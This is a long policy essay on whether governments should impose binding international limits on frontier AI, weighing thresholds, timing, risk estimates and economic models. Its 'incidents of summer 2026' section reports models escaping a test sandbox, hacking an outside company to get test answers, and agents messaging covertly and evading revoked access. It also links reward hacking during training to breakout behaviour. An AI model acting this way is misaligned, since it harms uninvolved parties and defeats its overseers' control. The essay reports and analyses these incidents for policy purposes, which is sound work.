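| Automated AI research | Hardly, without access to the company | No | Probably |
| Estimated risk | No | No | Yes, if the estimate is right |
| Serious incidents | Often, if the harm spreads abroad | Partly | Rarely, except for near misses |
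| Safety falling behind | Partly | Partly | Yes |

No single trigger does well on every criterion. Compute is the easiest to observe but the least informative about danger, while risk is the most informative but the hardest to observe. It is therefore better to use compute to select models and audits to judge them, as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposes, than to rely on either alone. Incidents could serve as a backup trigger for models that fell below the compute threshold.

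The longer a response takes, the earlier its trigger must come. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that AI can handle (its time horizon) grows about tenfold in a year. Suppose negotiators thought a time horizon of 1,000 hours would be dangerous (an invented figure) and expected limits to take a year to come into effect. They would need to set the trigger at about 100 hours, or 43 hours if measurements could be off by a factor of 2.3. Models are at 27 hours today and would pass 43 in under three months. If Naam is right that such figures greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, this trigger would come years too soon. Preparing the inspectors and legal powers in advance would shorten the response and let negotiators set a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms.

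The hardest part to agree on may be who decides that a threshold has been crossed, because that finding would trigger the limits. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could each block a formal finding against itself. The UN's scientific panel has members from many countries, but its co-chairs avoid making recommendations, and a panel that could shut down training runs would face heavy political pressure. The World Trade Organization's rule on retaliation suggests a compromise in which a technical body would make the finding and the limits would begin automatically unless every party voted to stop them. A government could still defy the finding, but it could not prevent one just by withholding its consent.

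## Should governments act before the danger is proven?

Whoever declares that AI has crossed a threshold will have to judge from incomplete evidence. Waiting would improve the evidence, but the danger might arrive first. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many companies and workers depend on it that change is slow and expensive.

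Delay is especially risky with AI. By METR's measure, the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, so a three-year negotiation would span ten doublings, a 1,024-fold increase. If the trend held, models that could complete 27-hour tasks when talks began would complete tasks of about 27,600 hours when they ended, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. This isn't a forecast, since the trend could easily slow, and task length doesn't measure danger. But even with a doubling every seven months, three years would bring a 35-fold increase, to about 950 hours, and negotiators would be finishing a text about models far weaker than the ones companies were training by then.

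### The precautionary case

The case for acting early is that governments can lift limits on AI if the danger turns out to be small, but it may be impossible to undo the harm if they do nothing and the danger is real. Unneeded limits would still delay progress by some years, and critics point out that some of the damage would be permanent, because people would die waiting for treatments. But extinction would be so much worse that the argument still holds. It is much weaker for harms that societies can recover from, such as a wave of cyberattacks.

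Supporters of early action also assume that proof would come too late, because the only conclusive evidence that developers can't control a superintelligence might be losing control of one. Sceptics can answer that technologies usually fail in small ways first, and that AI has already done so. But the failures that outsiders hear about may not be representative. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who points out that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm third parties. Incidents inside a company's own systems can stay hidden.

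Another premise is that uncertainty itself calls for caution. *Climate Endgame*, a paper on worst-case climate change, recommends the minimax criterion for highly uncertain problems, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule gives little guidance on AI, because the worst outcome of having no limits is extinction, but the worst outcome of strict limits might be a nuclear war over a suspected data centre, or a secret project that succeeds because everyone else stopped. Choosing between these policies requires at least a rough idea of how likely each outcome is.

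### The evidence-first case

People who want evidence of danger before governments act argue that early limits will probably restrict the wrong things. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models it had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got round one model's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported that many less capable models could do the same. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, the order singled out two models for an ability that was already common.

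The order was also easy to correct. Anthropic, Amazon and the government reviewed the evidence together, and Anthropic prepared to bring the model back within weeks. Collingridge's answer to his dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong. A national order is easier to reverse than a treaty that needs the consent of rival powers to change. This is more a reason to make early treaty limits easy to adjust than a reason to have none.

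The case for waiting also assumes that delay does little harm because governments can move fast once they have proof. The June order supports this for a single government dealing with a company on its own territory. An international agreement would take longer because each state also has to persuade the others, and the arithmetic above suggests how far AI could advance in the meantime.

The evidence-first side also worries about false alarms. If governments restrict AI and nothing bad happens, voters may conclude that the experts exaggerated and ignore the next warning. This is a serious problem for any early limit, because successful prevention looks much like a false alarm. But the same argument could justify waiting indefinitely, so people who want to wait for proof should say in advance what evidence would be enough. Otherwise, they could judge every incident insufficient.

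### Does it take a crisis?

Both sides assume that governments would respond to good evidence. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for Chatham House, a policy institute in London. They find that present politics make binding, enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI governance "close to impossible". They think rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis, such as AI failures that freeze financial markets. They don't want a crisis, and they describe preparing for one as second-best.

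The financial crisis of 2007–08 is one of three past crises used for comparison. All the major economies faced failing banks at once, experts understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and the G20 already existed. New rules on bank capital followed, along with the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system.

In May 2017, WannaCry, a malicious program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority or a plan to act.

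COVID-19 was far deadlier than either, killing more than 7 million people by official counts, yet it led to few lasting international institutions or rules. Governments blamed each other, people disputed where the virus came from, and the World Health Organization could not enforce its rules.

The scale of a disaster is therefore a poor guide to what governments do afterwards. Wilkinson and colleagues expect lasting rules when the problem is undeniable, the harm falls on all the major powers about equally, technical experts already have standing, and institutions are ready to act.

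Three cases are too few to establish this, and a study of crises alone can't show that agreements need a crisis. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, banned nuclear weapons from orbit before any state had stationed one there. The crises also had milder results than those hoped for in the report on AI. The Basel III bank capital rules are a standard that countries write into their own laws, not a treaty. The norms on cyberattacks that WannaCry helped to clarify aren't binding either. The convention that followed Chernobyl was binding, but it covered only notification of accidents. The crises mostly sped up standard-setting, soft law and the exchange of information, so they are weak evidence that a crisis would lead to binding limits.

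### The incidents of summer 2026

The most serious warning so far about AI came in July 2026, four months after the Chatham House report. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in a closed environment, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien describe in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* how the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, but OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July, over a week after it began. Covino and colleagues call this the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation on their own from start to finish.

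OpenAI had already missed a smaller warning. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, reports that the company's agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and that their changes to an internal system caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI revoked their access, patched the system and continued training. Within days, the agents had found another way to communicate.

Other developers then checked their own records. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had entered real computer systems from a test environment mistakenly connected to the internet, and Meta found similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August. *Anthropic pauses some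 AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks.

In late July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described a consensus that no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone. The pauses show that companies can stop part of their work for a few weeks without a treaty, but they are weak evidence of whether a company would stop for a year while its rivals carried on. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan quotes, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading developers.

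The US government's first response was mild. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that President Trump's technology adviser was monitoring the incident. Two members of Congress proposed letting officials order the shutdown of a dangerous model, and six proposed mandatory security audits. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), House members asked OpenAI to publish its logs.

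In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, state lawmakers Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called the incidents a "warning shot" and asked developers to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Covino and colleagues think the attack fell below the reporting thresholds in the lawmakers' own laws in New York, Illinois and California, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it.

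The incidents may have had more influence on diplomacy. Asia Times (2026) notes that news of planned US–China talks on AI broke on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its role, so the attack almost certainly didn't prompt them. But it helped give them a subject. The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* reported in September that the two governments had announced the talks without an agenda but now had one. The article predicted that the talks would produce, at best, a channel through which each side could report an incident and be believed. Such a channel would be useful, but it would be far less than a binding limit.

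The Chatham House criteria gave little reason to expect much more. The facts were fairly clear and cybersecurity experts had standing, but the known harm was small and fell mainly on American companies, and the national AI institutes had no formal authority in a crisis. The summer's events are therefore a weak test of whether a real disaster would produce binding limits, but they are better evidence that near misses alone don't produce them quickly.

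What researchers learned about the causes of the incidents also supports the evidence-first side. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed practice tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems. The same model without that training misbehaved less. Anthropic doesn't think cheating is the only cause, but if it is an important one, inspecting the tasks companies train on would address this danger more directly than a cap on training compute. A treaty drafted in 2023 probably would not have included such inspections.

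### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

Laboratory experiments designed with climate change in mind help explain why uncertain danger is a poor basis for cooperation. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put people in groups of ten. Each player had ten chips that cost €0.10 to contribute and ten that cost €1. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Before deciding what to contribute, players could propose a group target and pledge an amount.

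Without the €15 loss, this would be a prisoner's dilemma. A cheap chip brings the group €0.50, but the player who pays €0.10 for it gets back only €0.05. But if everyone gives 15 chips, the group just reaches the threshold of 150, and each player has spent €6. A player who gave nothing would save the €6 but lose €0.75 in shared returns and €15 in the catastrophe. Nobody gains by cheating, so "nature herself enforces" the agreement, as Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, and it needs no outside enforcement.

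In other groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with each number equally likely. Within that range, each additional chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 return included, an expensive chip is worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the player who pays €1 for it. Each player therefore does better by holding back the expensive chips, even though the group does best if everyone gives everything.

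People behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Groups that knew the threshold generally avoided the catastrophe, while cooperation collapsed in groups that didn't know it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When the threshold was uncertain, players also pledged less than they had proposed and gave less than they had pledged.

Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the amount of uncertainty that cooperation can survive. Theory predicts a dividing line, and the payoffs above show where it comes from. If the possible thresholds span *w* chips, one more chip cuts the risk by 1/*w*, so giving the last expensive chip is worthwhile when

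15/*w* + 0.05 ≥ 1, or *w* ≤ 15.8.

Players can sustain full cooperation if they know the threshold is between 143 and 157, but not if it could be anywhere from 135 to 165. The experiment confirmed that their behaviour is very sensitive to uncertainty about the threshold.

A warning can help if it is precise enough. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports a 2025 experiment in which a signal that located the threshold to within 10% of its true value increased cooperation, though not reliably, while one that located it only to within 30% had no such effect. Earlier work reviewed in the paper found that groups contribute more when facing an uncertain threshold than when facing none, but often not enough.

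For AI, this suggests that governments need to agree on where the danger begins more than on how bad it would be. They are nowhere near locating that point to within 10%. Even METR's estimates of a single model's ability have sometimes been far less precise than that, and there is no agreed level at which ability becomes dangerous.

Under the formula, cooperation could survive an uncertainty range of about 63 chips instead of 16 if the loss were €60 instead of €15. Cooperation can therefore survive more uncertainty when a catastrophe is very large compared with what governments give up through restraint, provided they believe in the danger.

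Negotiators can't remove the uncertainty by choosing a number. Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) note that climate negotiators first agreed on 2°C as the limit for dangerous warming in the Copenhagen Accord, but the agreement didn't make scientists any surer of where the danger starts. In AI, nothing happens automatically when a training run passes 10^24 FLOP, so if states choose that figure as a limit, the treaty has to impose the penalty that was automatic in the laboratory.

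Governments also differ from the players, who had equal resources, faced the same loss, and could not gain a military advantage by holding back contributions. Hurlstone, who reviewed experiments of this kind, lists inequality in wealth, responsibility and exposure to risk among the things that affect cooperation. In the game, a generous player can also make up for a selfish one because contributions are added together, whereas a single AI project might cause the catastrophe however carefully everyone else behaved. However, governments can spend years setting up inspections and penalties, which the players could not do.

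### Act now, wait or prepare

Governments could impose limits now, wait for an agreed sign of danger, or build the institutions now and activate the limits only if that sign appears. An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose limits cause a loss of 4 units and a catastrophe causes a loss of 100. Limits prevent the catastrophe if they start in time. A government that waits has a 40% chance of getting a convincing warning early enough to act on it. Preparation causes a loss of 0.5 and raises that chance to 80%, because a prepared government needs less time to respond. The table gives the expected loss from each choice at different probabilities that the danger is real.

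| Response | 1% chance of danger | 10% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 0.6 | 6.2 | 12.3 |
| Prepare, then act on a warning | 0.7 | 2.8 | 5.1 |

With these numbers, waiting is best if the chance of danger is below about 1.3%, acting now is best above about 15%, and preparing is best in between. Much of the disagreement over timing may therefore be about the size of the risk, even when people argue about standards of proof. The rest is about whether a usable warning will come. If preparation raised the chance of a usable warning to only 60%, acting now would be best once the chance of danger reached about 8%.

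The quality of early limits also matters. Suppose limits drafted today had a one in five chance of missing the real danger, while limits drafted after a warning had none. Preparing would then be better than acting now at every level of risk. But this assumes that preparing doesn't commit governments to the wrong design, as a treaty built around counting chips might.

Preparing for a possible slowdown has unusually broad support. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* covers "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter in which employees of the leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI. The letter doesn't call for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use if slowing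 down ever becomes necessary. OpenAI endorsed the letter and said the need may arise "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Such wording lets people who disagree about the danger sign the same text, but it postpones deciding when to use the tools.

Wilkinson and colleagues describe what governments could prepare. AI institutes would get formal powers in a crisis, officials would have private channels to their counterparts abroad, and developers would build in ways to shut models down. Governments would also write emergency powers that start automatically under defined conditions, subject to the courts. Automatic rules have a precedent in finance, where banks that score above set thresholds for their importance to the financial system have faced closer supervision and higher capital requirements since the 2008 crisis. CNAS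 (2025) similarly recommends that the US government improve its ability to follow AI developments, change policy quickly and respond to incidents. Much of this preparation would be useful even if no limit ever came into force.

They also recommend "off-the-shelf" treaties, which diplomats draft in advance and keep ready. This saves only some of the negotiating time, because their plan leaves the hardest parts (enforcement, the sharing of burdens and limits on sovereignty) until states approve the text and bring it into force, when governments would be in the middle of an emergency. A dormant treaty that states had already ratified would save much more time. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty works partly like this, since its audits start at once but a pause depends on what they find. If activation took three months, the length of task that AI can handle would grow 1.8-fold at the current pace,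 compared with a thousandfold during a three-year negotiation.

Limits that stay dormant until a trigger is met also have problems. Companies might rush to finish large training runs before then, which would bring the danger closer. Thresholds would go out of date unless someone kept revising them, and legislatures tend to cut the budgets of agencies that have had nothing to do for years. A government could also sign while the limits did not yet restrict it, then refuse to apply them when its own companies were about to build something extremely valuable. Regular exercises and inspections during the dormant period would reduce this last risk, because other states would have an early reason to doubt a government that turned inspectors away.

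## Would binding limits do more good than harm?

A strict agreement like MIRI's draft might not make the world better off, even if the United States and China signed it, most other countries joined, and every member complied. That would depend on where AI development would have led without the agreement and on how much harm the limits themselves did.

The argument for limits has four premises:

1. Continued frontier development carries a large risk of catastrophe.
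2. The harm would cross borders, so a country can't protect itself just by restricting its own developers.
3. Extra time would make AI safer.
4. Lighter measures, such as shared standards and domestic licensing, would not reduce the risk enough.

### How large is the risk?

Published estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI run from a few percent to near certainty, partly because people are estimating different things. Evan Hubinger leads work at Anthropic on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend). The Center for AI Safety reported that in September 2026 he gave a personal estimate of more than a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, though he judged current models low-risk. Scher and colleagues quote two estimates that cover more than extinction. Yoshua Bengio said in 2023 that there was a 20% chance AI would turn out "catastrophic", and Dario Amodei has given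 10–25% for a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone.

The broadest evidence on existential risk from AI is a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, as Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* The mean was above 10%.

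Scher and colleagues base their own worry on how developers make AI. Nobody can read the numbers inside a trained model well enough to explain why it made a particular choice, or adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Developers also still fail to stop models from cheating on tasks and lying to users, which should be easier than controlling a superintelligence.

None of these estimates rests on a record of past cases, and knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone a good forecaster. Some researchers also reject the picture of AI that the high estimates assume. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers clearly rejected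 the papers AI agents wrote when asked to do open-ended research. That is some evidence against an imminent runaway, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to write a good paper alone.

An estimate of 0.1% or 90% would be hard to defend on this evidence. Whether 5% or 10% is "large" depends on what people would give up to reduce it.

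### Would the harm cross borders?

An engineered pandemic or a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger every country. Other AI harms are much less likely to cross borders. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American power grids and other critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. If a faulty AI system blacked out Texas, the damage would be mostly domestic, and the US government could regulate the operators without China's agreement. Cross-border harm is therefore a reason to limit the most dangerous systems, but a poor reason for a treaty on AI in general.

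Any limit would also have to cover everyone who could cause the harm. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint US–Chinese pause with no enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps two years.

### Does more time make AI safer?

The time gained from binding limits helps only if safety researchers get closer to solving the problem while the limits last. They can study existing models, and Scher and colleagues think the work may take decades.

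In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that a year of safety research is worth much more at some times than at others. Until developers can build human-level AI, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess at its design. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid progress at that point, then about a year of fairly fast progress, before the easier problems run out. A limit imposed years too early would add years of slow progress before the faster progress could begin.

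This is a good argument for a late limit if the new system stays under control while people study it. If it could already deceive its testers or copy itself, the most productive months would also be the most dangerous. For this reason, MIRI's draft would stop development before AI could automate AI research.

### Would lighter measures be enough?

Amodei proposes a middle course in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), which compares frontier models to aircraft. Independent testers would examine each model for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model's release. He adds that AI may "perhaps relatively soon" resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and need stricter rules, but he does not want to write those rules yet.

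Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises an earlier version of this step-by-step approach, in which transparency laws would come first and supply the evidence for stricter ones. Amodei himself estimated that powerful AI was one or two years away, which left little time to collect evidence and then legislate. Mandatory testing is a faster route, but it also requires legislation.

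Scher and colleagues object that regulators don't know how to align a superintelligence either, so a licence would not make one safe. A regulator could, however, refuse the licence for that reason. If the United States and China both did so, domestic law would have the same effect as a treaty. But each government would be tempted to lower its standard when the other's companies pulled ahead. Lighter measures are enough only if governments would keep strict rules without knowing whether their rivals were doing the same. Nobody has tested whether they would, because no government has yet refused to license a frontier model on safety grounds.

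### What would limits cost?

The greatest harm from binding limits could be delayed medical progress. Bostrom counts about 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence might prevent many of them. Supporters of limits can answer that people could keep using existing AI, and that discovering drugs is often not the slowest step. Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation, and Kapoor and colleagues want to know how to make testing faster. Quicker trials would save lives with or without a treaty. This answer works for a limit of two or three years, but if the limit lasted several decades, most people now alive would miss whatever cures a safe superintelligence could have found.

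Limits would also concentrate power. Under MIRI's draft, two governments would oversee most of the world's advanced computing. Such control could be far-reaching. The American order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models barred even the company's own foreign employees, as Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* points out. Bostrom warns that limits with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, with less democratic oversight and more risk of a coup. But a race concentrates power too, and whoever won it might dominate everyone else. A ban that also covered armies would leave nobody with that advantage, and Bostrom accepts that it might avoid some of these dangers if it were verified.

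The surveillance would at first fall mainly on data centres and a few thousand researchers, and ordinary people would notice little. For the researchers it would be severe: MIRI proposes that anyone who moves to a non-member state to continue banned research should risk arrest. As training methods improved, inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters of chips, so the monitoring would spread the longer the limits lasted. Bostrom fears that the enforcement system could eventually become totalitarian. A short agreement carries much less of this risk than an indefinite one.

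This question assumes that members comply, but some states might never join. MIRI concedes that if only some countries join, the cautious ones would slow down while reckless ones continue, and researchers could move to the reckless ones. It replies that outsiders would have few chips, because Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes machines essential to producing them. Democracies would also give up their lead over authoritarian states, even if everyone complied. How bad that is depends on whether the lead would have made them safer.

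A limit could also end badly. The sudden jump in capability described earlier would be worse if chips had improved as well as methods, and people would have no experience with the systems in between. In Bostrom's extreme case, a pause lasts until someone can build superintelligence on a home computer, at which point no government could control it. He also worries that a pause might never end, because at each deadline waiting a little longer would look safer. Raising the cap in steps helps with both problems.

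Enforcement could start a war. MIRI's draft allows military strikes as a last resort, and MIRI cites the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent for disrupting banned projects, but a strike on a nuclear-armed state would be far more dangerous. If enforcement made a war that killed a tenth of humanity five percentage points more likely, the expected deaths would equal those from half a percentage point of extinction risk. Supporters reply that an unrestrained race could also cause a war, as Katzke and Futerman argued. Nobody can say with much confidence which danger is greater, though enforcement would probably be less likely to start a war if all the nuclear powers had accepted the limits.

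### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, and that every year of using it carries a chance δ of killing everyone. He values a year of life for the average American at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. One more year of AI therefore adds 10% to all later consumption but carries a chance δ of losing all later years, each worth six years' consumption. It is worthwhile if

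6 × δ < 10%, or δ < 1.7%.

If AI carries a 2% annual risk of extinction, people should stop using it immediately. If the risk is 1%, they should continue until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. When they reach that point depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich at a 33% total risk of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% total risk.

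Jones then considers a one-off gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently speeds up growth. If people survive, AI may also halve the death rate, which in the model raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

| Value of γ | Growth of 10% | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Unlimited wealth at once |
|---|---|---|---|
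| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, but longer lives justify a large one. If the risk is 5–10%, as the median answers of surveyed researchers suggest, someone with a γ of 2 should refuse the gamble if AI would bring only 10% growth, but accept it if AI would also double life expectancy. People may therefore disagree about an AI treaty because they disagree about how much AI would improve medicine.

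These cutoffs are too favorable to AI for judging a temporary limit, because Jones compares using AI now with never using it. He acknowledges that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, which many people would reject.

Leaving out the option of waiting also explains an odd result about future generations. With unlimited wealth and γ at 2, giving the future more weight cuts the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer. But they could also live longer if people built the AI later and more safely.

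### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom does include waiting. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette and prefers that of a patient with fatal heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching it now and never, and *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching gives people longer lives on average when

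(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%.

If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the cutoff would be 33%.

A patient can also postpone the operation until surgeons improve. If developers launch after *t* years, a person's expected remaining life is

E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*t*/40)) × 40 + e^(−*t*/40) × (1 − *p*) × 1,400

where *p* is the risk of extinction at launch. The first part counts the years people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance of a safe launch and by the long life that follows.

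The best delay depends on the starting risk, *p*, and how quickly safety research reduces it. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months for a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50%. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the best delay is 2.6 years. At a starting risk of 10%, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least about 2.2 percentage points, because about 2.5% of people would die in the meantime.

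Bostrom's formula also gives a break-even point for a limit of fixed length. In the table below, the limit is worthwhile if the risk without it is higher than the figure shown. The last column is based only on whether humanity survives, and assumes for illustration that other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity.

| Length of limit | People alive today, if the limit removes the risk | People alive today, if it halves the risk | Survival of humanity, if it halves the risk |
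|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 5 years | 11% | 20% | 1% |
| 10 years | 21% | 35% | 2% |
| 20 years | 38% | 55% | 4% |

At a risk of 10%, a ten-year limit would be a bad deal for people now alive even if it made superintelligence perfectly safe, but it would be a very good one for humanity's survival. The break-even risk changes by a factor of 14 or more depending on whose interests count, which is a bigger difference than that between most experts' estimates. But even someone who cares mainly about humanity's future shouldn't wait for zero risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching against the other dangers that build up during a delay, and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational.

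Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and warns that they matter for an overall verdict. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the position in Bostrom's paper accelerationist and finds it abhorrent. The paper is incomplete as a guide to policy, because most people would mind humanity ending, not just their own deaths. But it shows that a long-lasting limit would require the present generation to give up a lot.

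The figure of 1,400 years matters almost as much. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, a ten-year limit that halved the risk would break even at 12% instead of 35%. Discounting the future by 3% a year also favours waiting, and lengthens the eight-month delay to 2.6 years. Old and sick people have more reason than young and healthy people to want superintelligence soon, because they are less likely to survive a delay.

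Under many of the assumptions he considers, Bostrom finds it best to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it fully. He thinks the least risky way to pause is for the leading developer to use up its lead over competitors, since this needs no new authority and ends automatically when they catch up. He worries more about a global prohibition, but thinks a US–Chinese agreement to suspend large training runs for a fixed period might be useful, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. This would be a binding limit, though a much shorter and later one than MIRI wants.

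### Resilience and domestic reform

Kapoor and colleagues would put most of the effort into resilience rather than binding limits. They expect AI to improve quickly, but they think it will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they look for defences that would work even if dangerous people had such models. They call this kind of resilience the most neglected part of AI safety.

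Kapoor and colleagues argue that many AI executives and many of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly assume a superintelligence would overcome every legal, practical and institutional obstacle. This assumption leads the critics to concentrate on slowing its development. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing development can gain valuable time, but they object when protecting the status quo becomes the goal, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

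Resilience has a big practical advantage: a country can start on its own and benefit even if no other country does. Utilities can keep manual controls for the power grid, and hospitals can keep working backups. Resilience also protects against old models, stolen models and ordinary human attackers, none of which a cap on new training would stop.

Measures such as backups and vaccines work less well where attackers have the advantage. Amodei thinks this may make severe biological threats much harder to manage than cyberattacks. Against a superintelligence working to defeat its human opponents, such measures might not help at all. Kapoor and colleagues would reply that no system gets that kind of power unless people and institutions give it access. This disagreement is more about facts than values.

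There is a strong case for spending more on reducing AI risk, whatever governments decide about limits. Jones points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he models, even after allowing for the chance that the money achieves little and giving no weight to future generations. The same reasoning implies that limits could be worthwhile even if they were quite expensive, provided they reduced the risk.

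### A lead for one coalition

In his essay, Amodei writes that he would rather democracies hold a lead in AI than share limits with their rivals. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making machines with each other, deny them to adversaries, and make membership attractive enough that other countries would want to join and accept the coalition's standards. He expects AI to become the main source of military power, and writes that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He also fears that autocracies could use AI to make their rule permanent.

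This is a serious consideration for anyone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction. A leader with no close rival could also slow down for safety without anyone's permission. But the lead has to be long enough, and Bostrom puts the current gap between the top developers at a few months. The strategy also assumes that the leader would pause to make its system safe rather than get further ahead, and that the countries it shut out would not respond with sabotage or war. Controls on chips might lengthen the lead but would also make a hostile response more likely.

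A coalition can hold a lead in AI and still accept limits. Amodei himself called in September for slower development, and a coalition that is ahead has more to offer in a negotiation than one that is level with its rivals. The two goals conflict when the coalition has to decide whether to give up its lead.

### When would limits be better than the alternatives?

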